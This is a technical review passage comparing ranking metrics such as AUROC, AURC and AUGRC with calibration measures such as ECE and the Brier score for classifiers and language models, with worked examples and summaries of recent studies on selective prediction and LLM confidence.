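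*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals from the same language model. One is an entropy score, such as semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers a question several times. The other is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The entropy score is not a probability, so the paper uses logistic regression to combine the two signals into one score, which did better than entropy alone in most of the tests. Neither signal had to be calibrated beforehand, but the regression needed labelled answers to put them on a common scale.

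The value also matters when a probability is shown to a person. A doctor may weigh a diagnosis against facts that the developer does not know, such as how dangerous the treatment would be for a particular patient, so the developer cannot choose the cut-off in advance. The display could instead show that the prediction is among the model's least confident 5%, which requires only the order, but the doctor would not learn from this how often such predictions are wrong.

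Finally, if a model's confidences are calibrated, we can estimate its error rate on unlabelled data from their average. For the overconfident model, this estimate would be far too low. The order alone cannot provide an estimate, because the same ranking is compatible with any number of errors.

### Whether thresholds and recalibration carry over

Recalibration can correct a model's probabilities, but it requires labelled data from the setting where the model will be used, and so does choosing a cut-off. Suppose another hospital uses the overconfident model, and its accuracy there is still 90% but its confidence is 0.99 when it is right and 0.98 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is still 1. But a cut-off of 0.995 from the first hospital would reject every prediction, as would a recalibration map from there that turns 0.99 into 0. In the test with a 3-point penalty, the model would then score 0 instead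 of the 0.9 it could get with a cut-off between 0.98 and 0.99.

Moon found a similar problem with real models. The confidence score was the probability a model assigned to "correct" when asked to check its own answer. Moon recalibrated this score and had a program apply the threshold. When the recalibration was fitted on labels from the test questions themselves, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a target of 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects, the method did worse than the instruction at 0.75.

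Checking that a model meets a strict error target takes a lot of labelled data, even when the setting stays the same. To be 95% sure that the error rate above a given cut-off is below 1%, a user needs 299 accepted examples with no errors.

More labels will not help if the ranking is poor among the most confident predictions. Phillips and colleagues chose cut-offs on held-out questions for target error rates between 5% and 30%, then checked them on test questions from the same dataset. When Ministral 8B, a small language model, answered biomedical questions, cut-offs based on entropy missed the strict targets by a wide margin. Adding the probe brought the error rates much closer. When a method answered no questions, they used its error rate without abstention, so part of the gap may come from this convention rather than from wrong answers a user would see.

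Semantic entropy was almost exactly zero for many of Qwen3 4B's correct and incorrect answers on TriviaQA, so no cut-off could separate those answers. The AUROC was still 0.844, because it averages over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and in most pairs the two entropies were not both near zero.

A clinical study shows that poor ranking is easily mistaken for poor calibration. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested MedFuse, which combines health records with chest X-rays, and other models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. They calculated the classification AUROC for all patients. They also calculated a selective AUROC for the patients left after the model refers its most uncertain cases to an expert, and averaged it over different referral rates.

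| Version of MedFuse | Classification AUROC | Selective version | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.08 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 1.97 |
| Retrained with more weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.88 |

Referring uncertain cases made the original model's results worse. Lechuga López and colleagues describe a model that is uncertain when it is right and certain when it is wrong. This is a failure of ranking, though they attribute the worse results to miscalibration, especially for rare conditions. Temperature scaling cannot reorder yes-or-no predictions for a single condition, which is consistent with the selective result staying at 0.705. Retraining can change the order, and it raised the selective result to 0.764 even though ECE more than doubled.

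## What other measures of confidence detect, and whether they compare models fairly

Most of the common alternatives to AUROC also depend only on the order of the confidences, so they can't detect miscalibration either. Some alternatives, unlike AUROC, reflect how many errors the model makes. Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison between models should do that.

### Measures that use only the order

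To compute AUROC for the ten predictions used earlier, an evaluator needs only their marks, sorted from the highest confidence to the lowest. With C for a correct prediction and E for an error, the list is

$$C,\ C,\ C,\ C,\ E,\ C,\ E,\ C,\ E,\ E$$

The five measures below need nothing more than this list.

| Measure | What it is | Ten predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision in flagging errors, averaged over the levels of recall | 0.854 |
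| False positive rate at 95% true positive rate | Share of errors that pass the strictest threshold accepting at least 95% of correct predictions | 0.50 |
| AURC | Error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all coverages | 0.164 |
| Excess AURC | AURC minus the lowest AURC possible with the same number of errors | 0.051 |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy | Largest share of inputs the model can answer with at least 90% of its answers correct | 0.40 |

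AURC is the average of the model's error rates as it answers one input, then two, and so on up to all ten. The error rate is 0 for the first four steps, then 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, so AURC is 0.164. If the four errors came last in the list, AURC would be 0.113, so the excess is 0.051.

A strictly increasing map does not change the list, so it cannot change any of these values. The map that squeezed the ten confidences into the range 0.950 to 0.995 doubled their Brier score but left the whole table unchanged. Two of the measures use a threshold, but the evaluator sets it by the share of predictions that pass or by their accuracy, so it moves with the scale. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, reports coverage at several target error rates. It finds each threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection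 with guaranteed risk (SGR), which works on any scale.

An accuracy-confidence curve can expose miscalibration because it uses fixed confidence thresholds. It shows, for each confidence value, the accuracy of all predictions above it. At 0.8, the original ten predictions have an accuracy of 100%, since only the top four are above the threshold. On the squeezed scale, all ten are above it, and the accuracy is 60%. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, consider this a defect, because models with different temperatures have different numbers of predictions above each value. They recommend fixing the number of rejected inputs instead, which compares rankings more cleanly but discards the information that would have exposed the miscalibration.

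Pooling predictions from several models can change these measures, just as it can change AUROC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) splits its data into five parts and recalibrates each of the five resulting models with its own temperature. The study warns that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate AURCs, and it bases its conclusions on the separate ones.

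### Replacing the loss inside AURC

AURC usually counts an error as 1 and a correct prediction as 0. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) argues for allowing other losses, since accuracy is often a poor measure when one class is rare or when a model labels individual pixels. But changing the loss makes AURC sensitive to wrong probabilities only if the new loss depends on the predicted probabilities.

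A loss that reflects the harm done by each error does not. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, had AI judges estimate the consequences of failing on each of 15,000 questions for language models. In their scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, where $L$ depends on the question, and refusing an answerable question loses 2. Their measure, UtilityAUC, keeps the answers with the highest scores, replaces the others with refusals, and averages the points over all coverages. Any strictly increasing map of the scores leaves it unchanged. Yet Lei and colleagues also prove that, on an answerable question, the best policy is to answer when the probability $p$ of being correct satisfies

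$$p \geq \frac{L-2}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer loses 9 points, for example, the model should answer when $p$ is at least 0.7. A model that gives a confidence of 0.9 when its true chance of being right is 0.6 would answer when it should refuse, and UtilityAUC would not show why. In the main comparison of 20 models, the score was 1 if the model answered and 0 if it refused, so it did not include the model's confidence.

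Cross-entropy, the loss that the negative log-likelihood averages, does depend on the probabilities, and it is large for a confident error. Suppose the overconfident model from earlier has two classes. It is right 90% of the time, with a confidence of 0.999 when it is right and 0.99 when it is wrong. Its AURC is 0.005 with the usual 0/1 loss and 0.025 with cross-entropy. If its errors had a confidence of 0.6 instead, its AURC would still be 0.005 with the 0/1 loss but would fall to 0.006 with cross-entropy.

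In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) applied both versions of AURC to models that mark shadows in aerial photographs. They trained models on two of three US cities, tested them on the third, and compared them with models trained on the test city itself. On shadow pixels, the models trained on other cities had a higher AURC, by an average of 0.136 with 0/1 loss and 0.315 with cross-entropy, over 63 combinations of network, training method and city. The cross-entropy gap was larger in 60 of the 63.

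The second gap is 2.3 times the first, and Mittal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation with 0/1 loss misses more than half of the calibration failure. That conclusion does not follow from the ratio, because the two losses have different units. Cross-entropy depends on the base of the logarithm, so the ratio would be 3.3 with base 2 and about 1 with base 10. Cross-entropy also rises when a model makes more errors, so miscalibration cannot account for the whole cross-entropy gap.

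The 0/1 version also has an unusual meaning here, because the study sorts the shadow pixels by their predicted probability of being shadow. Pixels above 0.5 are correct and pixels below it are wrong, so the order is essentially perfect by construction, and the 0/1 version reflects only how many shadow pixels the model misses. Cross-entropy also registers lost confidence on the pixels that the model still gets right. Confidence on those pixels fell considerably in an unfamiliar city, where their average logit was 0.85 lower. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cross-entropy responds to something 0/1 loss cannot, but it is not good evidence of how much the 0/1 version leaves out.

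### AUGRC, a revision of AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, kept the 0/1 loss but changed what AURC averages. AURC averages selective risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of accepted predictions. Their generalized risk divides accepted errors by all predictions instead, which gives the share of all inputs on which the system gives a wrong answer without flagging it. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) averages this share over all coverages.

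Switching from AURC to AUGRC matters most for confident errors. If the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk is 100% at the lowest coverage, at least 50% at the next, and so on. Among 1,000 predictions, that error adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the confidence ranking, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 where AURC favoured the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. Deep Gamblers, which did better on both, trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain. The other method runs a classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how spread out the averaged prediction is. AURC favoured the other method because a handful of the 446 errors Deep Gamblers made were very confident. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may have penalised Deep Gamblers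 for mistakes in the dataset.

For 0/1 loss, AUGRC has a simple formula, with $a$ for accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

The ten predictions have an AUROC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 0.6, which gives 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. The formula also has an interpretation in terms of pairs. Draw two predictions at random, and call the draw bad if both are errors, or if one is an error and has the higher confidence. AUGRC is half the chance of a bad draw. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the chance itself, but it cannot exceed one half.)

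AUGRC's formula contains only AUROC and accuracy, so AUGRC cannot detect miscalibration either. The overconfident model scores 0.005, the best possible value for a model with 90% accuracy.

Whether AURC gives confident errors too much weight depends on what its average should measure. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected error rate among answered inputs (the selective risk) when someone picks the coverage at random. On that reading the heavy weight is appropriate, because errors among the top 1% of predictions seriously affect a user who accepts only those. Traub and colleagues reply that selective risk suits a system whose threshold is already fixed, but that a general benchmark should measure undetected errors as a share of all inputs. When they ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six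 datasets.

### The name "Calibration AUROC"

AUROC for detecting misclassifications is also called Calibration AUROC, which wrongly suggests that it measures calibration. The name comes from a study of comment moderation in which Kivlichan and colleagues introduced "Calibration AUC, a new class of calibration metrics". Calibration AUROC uses the ROC curve, and the other version uses the precision-recall curve. Both treat the model's errors as the cases to detect and its uncertainty as the score.

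If $p$ is the probability that a comment is toxic, the uncertainty score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. With two classes, sorting comments by this score gives the reverse of sorting them by confidence. Calibration AUROC is therefore the same measure as the AUROC discussed throughout this report.

Kivlichan and colleagues had a good reason to want a ranking measure, since their system uses uncertainty only to choose comments for review, but that doesn't justify calling it a measure of calibration. They describe calibration as whether a model's uncertainty is "indicative of the predictive error", which is looser than the usual requirement that stated confidence match observed accuracy. They also call a wrong but certain prediction over-confident and a correct but uncertain one under-confident. But the ROC curve covers every possible threshold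 between certain and uncertain, so "certain" only means more confident than the predictions below the threshold.

The name "Calibration AUROC" could mislead someone who takes "calibration" in its usual sense. The overconfident model has a Calibration AUROC of 1, although its errors have a confidence of 0.99. Model A from the investment example is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.5. Correcting a two-class model's probabilities with temperature scaling would improve its calibration without changing its Calibration AUROC.

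### Whether AUROCs of different models are comparable

Whether AUROCs can be compared between models is also disputed. Ashukha and colleagues argue that two models with different errors are solving different problems, because the examples to detect are each model's own errors. They conclude that the models' AUROCs "cannot be directly compared". They add that detecting unfamiliar inputs avoids this problem, because which inputs count as unfamiliar does not depend on the model.

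Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, constructed an example of how such a comparison can go wrong. They trained a DenseNet network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images. Then they imagined worse versions of it by counting its least confident correct predictions as wrong and keeping everything else the same. All values in the table are percentages.

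| Correct predictions made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision-recall area | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

The altered versions are never more accurate than the original at any threshold, yet their AUROC rises. The new errors have lower confidence than every remaining correct prediction, so they create no pairs in the wrong order. The total number of pairs grows from 470 × 9,530 (about 4.5 million) to 770 × 9,230 (about 7.1 million), so the share in the wrong order falls. AURC, by contrast, gets worse with each step.

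Some confidence methods change how the classifier is trained. Jaeger and colleagues worry that such a method could accidentally improve its AUROC while lowering accuracy, by adding errors that are easy to detect. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC would reveal the problem, but a researcher who wants a single ranking of methods would then have to decide how much weight to give each number. Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because it combines the two, with a weighting that follows from the task.

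Ding and colleagues' example proves that the model with the higher AUROC can be the worse one to use. The altered model's 300 new errors all have low confidence, so its higher AUROC correctly reflects that its confidence separates its errors from its correct predictions better than the original's did. A user would still prefer the original, which gets those 300 images right. Ashukha and colleagues' conclusion is therefore correct for choosing a model, but too strong for describing how well each model's confidence identifies that model's own errors.

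In the example, the new errors are also the ones that raise AUROC most. Among real models, lower accuracy does not reliably come with higher AUROC. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that accuracy and AUROC were strongly correlated within families of similar networks, but the direction depended on the family. AUROC improved as networks in the DLA family became larger and more accurate, but it got worse as networks in the XCiT family grew.

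Ding and colleagues found that larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had lower precision-recall areas but better AURCs. They attribute this pattern to larger networks making fewer errors, with more of the remaining errors having high confidence. However, part of the fall in precision-recall area would occur even if the ranking were no worse. A detector that flags predictions at random has a precision equal to the error rate, so the area tends to shrink as errors become rarer.

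### How much AURC rewards accuracy

Galil and colleagues object that AURC is very sensitive to accuracy. A researcher who sees it improve cannot tell whether the confidences got better or the classifier made fewer errors. By the formula for a perfect ranking from the investment example, a model with 70% accuracy and a perfect ranking has an AURC of 0.050, the same as a model with 95% accuracy and random confidences. AUGRC favours accuracy even more in this case, with 0.045 for the first model and 0.025 for the second.

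Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although it subtracts the best AURC possible for each model in order to remove that effect. A model with random confidences has an excess AURC of 0.049 at 95% accuracy and 0.250 at 70%, even though its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases. Subtracting the best possible AUGRC works better, because it leaves $(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)$, and dividing that by $a(1-a)$ gives exactly one minus AUROC.

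Proper scoring rules also track accuracy. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy of above 0.86 in their experiments, and above 0.95 after they set each model's temperature to its best value.

A model can have the better AURC and still fail to reach the accuracy a user needs, because AURC averages over all coverages. On ImageNet, EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer. But no threshold on EfficientNet's confidence yields answers that are more than 95% accurate, while the transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below one half. The transformer is therefore the better choice for a user who needs 95% accuracy, though EfficientNet is better for one who needs an answer for every photo. For this reason, Galil and colleagues recommend comparing models by their coverage at the required accuracy when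 that requirement is known. When it isn't, they favour AUROC, while Jaeger and colleagues favour AURC.

Much of the disagreement between these measures disappears when the models are equally accurate. Ding and colleagues prove that, for two models with the same accuracy, one has the higher ROC curve throughout exactly when it has the lower risk-coverage curve throughout. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can still disagree, because AURC gives more weight to confident errors. AUGRC always ranks equally accurate models the same way as AUROC, because at a fixed accuracy its formula depends only on AUROC. The objection about separate tests also does not apply when researchers compare several confidence scores for one fixed classifier, because every score must detect the same errors.

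## How far ranking and calibration come apart in trained models

The models with an AUROC of 1 in the earlier sections are invented. Trained models mostly have an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.95, and their calibration ranges from nearly perfect to very poor. Better ranking and better calibration often go together, but there are large exceptions in both directions, even within a single model.

### The same language model on different tasks

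*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measures AUROC and ECE for five open language models on seven tasks. On four tasks, the model picks from a fixed list of answers. Its confidence is the probability of its choice divided by the total probability of all the listed answers. On the other three, the model writes a free-form answer and then says whether that answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

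Dividing by the total can change the ranking, because the total differs from question to question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the division raised the AUROC of Gemma3 4B from 0.457 to 0.788.

The table compares two of the tasks with free answers: TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUROC | GSM8K ECE |
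|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.2% | 0.829 | 0.255 | 92.5% | 0.773 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.0% | 0.859 | 0.181 | 96.4% | 0.787 | 0.026 |
| Gemma3 4B | 53.4% | 0.775 | 0.411 | 86.1% | 0.686 | 0.121 |
| Gemma3 12B | 72.0% | 0.814 | 0.231 | 92.9% | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| GLM4 9B | 60.5% | 0.748 | 0.315 | 65.4% | 0.734 | 0.137 |

All five models rank their answers better on TriviaQA but are better calibrated on GSM8K. For example, Qwen3 4B has an AUROC of 0.829 on TriviaQA and 0.773 on GSM8K, but its ECE is nearly four times as high on TriviaQA.

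Much of the difference in ECE comes from how often the models are wrong, because a model that is always nearly certain has an ECE close to its error rate. On GSM8K, Qwen3 4B gets 7.5% of the questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.069. On the four tasks with fixed answers, Gemma3 4B has error rates of 16%, 22%, 30% and 37%, and ECEs of 0.154, 0.211, 0.295 and 0.357.

On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B also gives many answers a confidence close to 0. About 25% of its answers have a confidence below 0.1, 69% have a confidence of at least 0.9, and less than 6% fall in between. The model gets only 54% of the questions right, so even if every right answer were in the top group, that group's accuracy would be at most 78%. At least about a third of the model's errors must therefore have a confidence of 0.9 or more.

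A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Lower ECE is better, so a positive correlation between AUROC and ECE means that better ranking goes with worse calibration. Across the seven tasks, the correlation is positive for four of the models, from 0.18 for Gemma3 4B to 0.54 for Qwen3 4B. It is −0.86 for GLM4 9B because that model ranks and calibrates better on the fixed-answer tasks than on the others. These figures are rough because each is based on only seven tasks.

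### Why reinforcement learning may harm calibration

Xie and colleagues blame the last stage of training. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the model chooses A with probability $p$. Training the model to predict the right answer maximises

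$$0.6\ln p + 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.6$, the correct probability. Reinforcement learning with one point for each right answer maximises the expected reward instead:

$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

This is highest at $p = 1$, where the model always chooses A, so training pushes its confidence in A towards certainty.

Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO limit the size of each update, but repeated updates keep adding probability to any answer that scores even slightly better than expected. According to Xie and colleagues, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, has a similar effect. Its loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens, regardless of how likely each answer is to be right.

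As a remedy, the researchers add supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. The training data combines examples from all seven tasks with questions about whether the model's own answers are correct. For free-answer tasks, the model writes its own solutions and the researchers keep the correct ones. Training Qwen3 4B on the original GSM8K solutions lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. The table compares this fine-tuning with further GRPO and DPO training on the same data, with results averaged over the seven tasks.

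| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Further GRPO training | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Fine-tuning improved both AUROC and ECE on every task. It could improve the ranking because it changes the whole network, unlike recalibrating a single score. The gains may be smaller on tasks outside the training data.

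The experiment supports the remedy better than the explanation. Further GRPO training lowered ECE rather than raising it. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which is plausible because the error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points and ECE by 2.8. But with DPO, the error rate fell by only 3.1 points while ECE fell by 4.6. Qwen3 4B had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show how reinforcement learning affects a model that starts out calibrated.

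On GSM8K, DPO moved ranking and calibration in opposite directions. ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047, while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

Xie and colleagues also tested a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the released model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of TriviaQA questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to just 31%. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so the threshold gave much finer control over how often the system looked up documents.

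They also credit calibration for the fine-tuned model's larger gain from lookups. That model gained 8.3 points of accuracy from looking up 19% of the questions, while the released model gained 7.9 points from looking up 22%. But for a fixed number of lookups, as for a fixed review budget, only the model's ranking of the questions matters, so this advantage must come from better ranking or better use of the documents.

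### Studies that measure only one property

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that reason at length before answering. Each model answered every question several times. One confidence score was the model's stated confidence, averaged over the runs that gave the most common answer. Another was agreement, the share of runs that gave that answer. A third averaged the two. The table gives mean AUROCs over 17 tasks in three subject areas.

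| Subject | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs | Both, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its runs worked better after two runs than either score alone did after eight. Del and colleagues chose AUROC over ECE and the Brier score because models often state their confidence on the wrong scale, and because agreement among a few runs can take only a few values. AUROC is a sensible choice for comparing such scores, but it doesn't measure how often an answer with a score of 0.9 is right.

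The combined score can be far from the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question twice and gives different answers. Agreement is 0.5, and the method picks one of the answers at random. At most one answer can be right, so over many such questions the picks are right at most half the time. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 each time, the combined score is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.7. Stretching the scale of the stated confidence before averaging it with agreement could also change the order of the combined scores, and therefore the AUROC.

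Measuring only calibration can be just as misleading. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the confidence Qwen2-VL-2B stated in words with a confidence taken from inside the model. On clean images, the stated confidence was almost always the same high value, and most answers were right. The reliability diagrams for the two measures looked the same, but AUROC was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal one.

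The paper recommends AUROC as the more informative measure for such models, but its results show why calibration still needs checking. In severe low light, ECE rose to 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for internal confidence, compared with roughly 0.02 to 0.12 in most other conditions.

Song and colleagues report ranking and calibration separately for a method that, as a language model reasons, updates the probability that its final answer will be correct. When the method used only a single numerical score as evidence, it improved the Brier score in all nine main settings, by 0.010 to 0.182, but its AUROC was below that of the best simpler method in eight of them. The contrast was largest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where the Brier score improved by 0.182 and AUROC was 0.107 lower.

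The two comparisons are not quite equivalent, because the method was compared with the best of several simpler methods on AUROC but only with a moving average on the Brier score. It ranked better when it had other evidence, such as phrases in which the model corrects itself. On the hardest MATH-500 questions, adding such text evidence put its AUROC 0.110 above that of the best simpler method.

### Decision models and GPT-6

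*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five decision models on 9,852 examples. A decision model chooses among answers that the user supplies and returns a probability for each, without writing text. Each model had to decide whether a text contained a particular type of error. The table gives averages over the five models. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy.

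| Type of error | AUROC | ECE | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up or unsupported facts | 0.75 | 0.134 | 0.08 |
| Conflict with the source text | 0.74 | 0.093 | 0.07 |
| Contradiction of known facts | 0.70 | 0.103 | 0.07 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.70 | 0.136 | 0.13 |
| Failure to follow instructions | 0.64 | 0.145 | 0.14 |

The models' AUROC was highest on made-up facts and clearly lower on self-contradiction, but their ECE was almost as high on made-up facts as on self-contradiction. Averaged over the error types, each model's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73.

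Of the five decision models, gpt-6-luna was the most overconfident. It gave 65% of its decisions a confidence of 0.9 or more, including 47% of its errors. The other four gave that much confidence to between 10% and 30% of their errors. Liu and colleagues also tested gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model that stated its own probabilities. It gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of 0.9 or more, including 69% of its errors.

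These shares alone do not prove miscalibration, since a calibrated model can make most of its errors at high confidence. Accuracy at high confidence is a better test. When gpt-6-luna's confidence was 0.9 or more, it was right only 77% of the time, while a calibrated model would be right at least 90%.

Liu and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts the log-odds of the true answer from the log-odds of the model's probability. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and the median slope for gpt-6-sol was 0.36. If the line passes through zero, a model probability of 0.95 at that slope corresponds to a true probability of about 0.74. Correcting this overconfidence would leave the AUROC unchanged, as temperature scaling does for two classes.

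In an audit published the same month, Brom compared two decision models on short requests like those people make to voice assistants. On English requests, the commercial model Jev had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.019. A version of the open model Laya had nearly the same AUROC, 0.884, but its ECE was 0.232, about 12 times as high. Laya was underconfident, and temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.022.

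Jev also made some very confident errors, but no more than its probabilities implied. Of its 862 English answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more, 5 (0.6%) were wrong. But Jev did much worse in Liu and colleagues' tests, with an ECE of at least 0.083 and an AUROC of at most 0.73. Across the decision models in those tests, including Jev, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

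### Stated confidence in frontier models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them to state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions involved spatial reasoning or precise calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a book, or for facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

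Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration and conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. However, its score equals that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, and the Brier score also depends on accuracy and ranking. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by only 0.040.

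A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105 and an accuracy of 70.5%. Giving every answer the same 70.5% confidence would have scored 0.208, so varying the confidence improved the volunteer's score by 0.103. The volunteer's confidences were therefore more useful than Gemini's, and Gemini matched the volunteer's Brier score by getting more questions right.

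Humanity's Last Exam is a larger test that also prompts models for their confidence. Scale AI's leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and lists their calibration error. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. Neither test reports AUROC, so a reader cannot tell whether a badly calibrated model still tends to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

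### Earlier results from image classifiers

In the largest comparison of the two properties, an older study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC and ECE. The negative sign means that classifiers with better ranking also tended to have better calibration. The relationship is moderate. The squared correlation is 0.19, so one ordering explains about a fifth of the variation in the other.

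The correlation was much stronger within some families of similar networks, but its direction varied. It was −0.74 for 33 ResNets and 0.76 for 28 XCiTs. The network with the higher AUROC would therefore usually be the better calibrated of two ResNets but the worse calibrated of two XCiTs. Among both the XCiTs and the DLA networks, ranking and calibration changed in opposite directions as the networks grew.

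Some changes to training improved both ranking and calibration. For example, knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, raised AUROC in almost every comparison and usually lowered ECE as well.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that several popular ways of improving calibration made ranking worse. They tested five methods that change how a network learns:

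- Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.
- Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one.
- Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently.
- CS-KD encourages similar predictions for images of the same class.
- The L1 method penalises large logits.

The table shows how far AUROC fell compared with ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over four types of network.

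| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Label smoothing | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| Focal loss | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| CS-KD | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| L1 penalty | 2.7 | 1.5 |

AUROC fell in all 40 combinations of method, network and dataset, although some of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. The biggest drop was from 90.8% to 81.9%, for label smoothing with a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10. With the same network and dataset, mixup reduced ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% but also lowered AUROC by 3.8 points. Focal loss reduced ECE more, to 1.60%, and left AUROC almost unchanged. On ImageNet, mixup, label smoothing and focal loss lowered AUROC by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

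Each of the five methods trains a different network, which makes different errors and may rank its predictions differently by confidence. These results are therefore consistent with the proof that strictly increasing maps leave AUROC unchanged.

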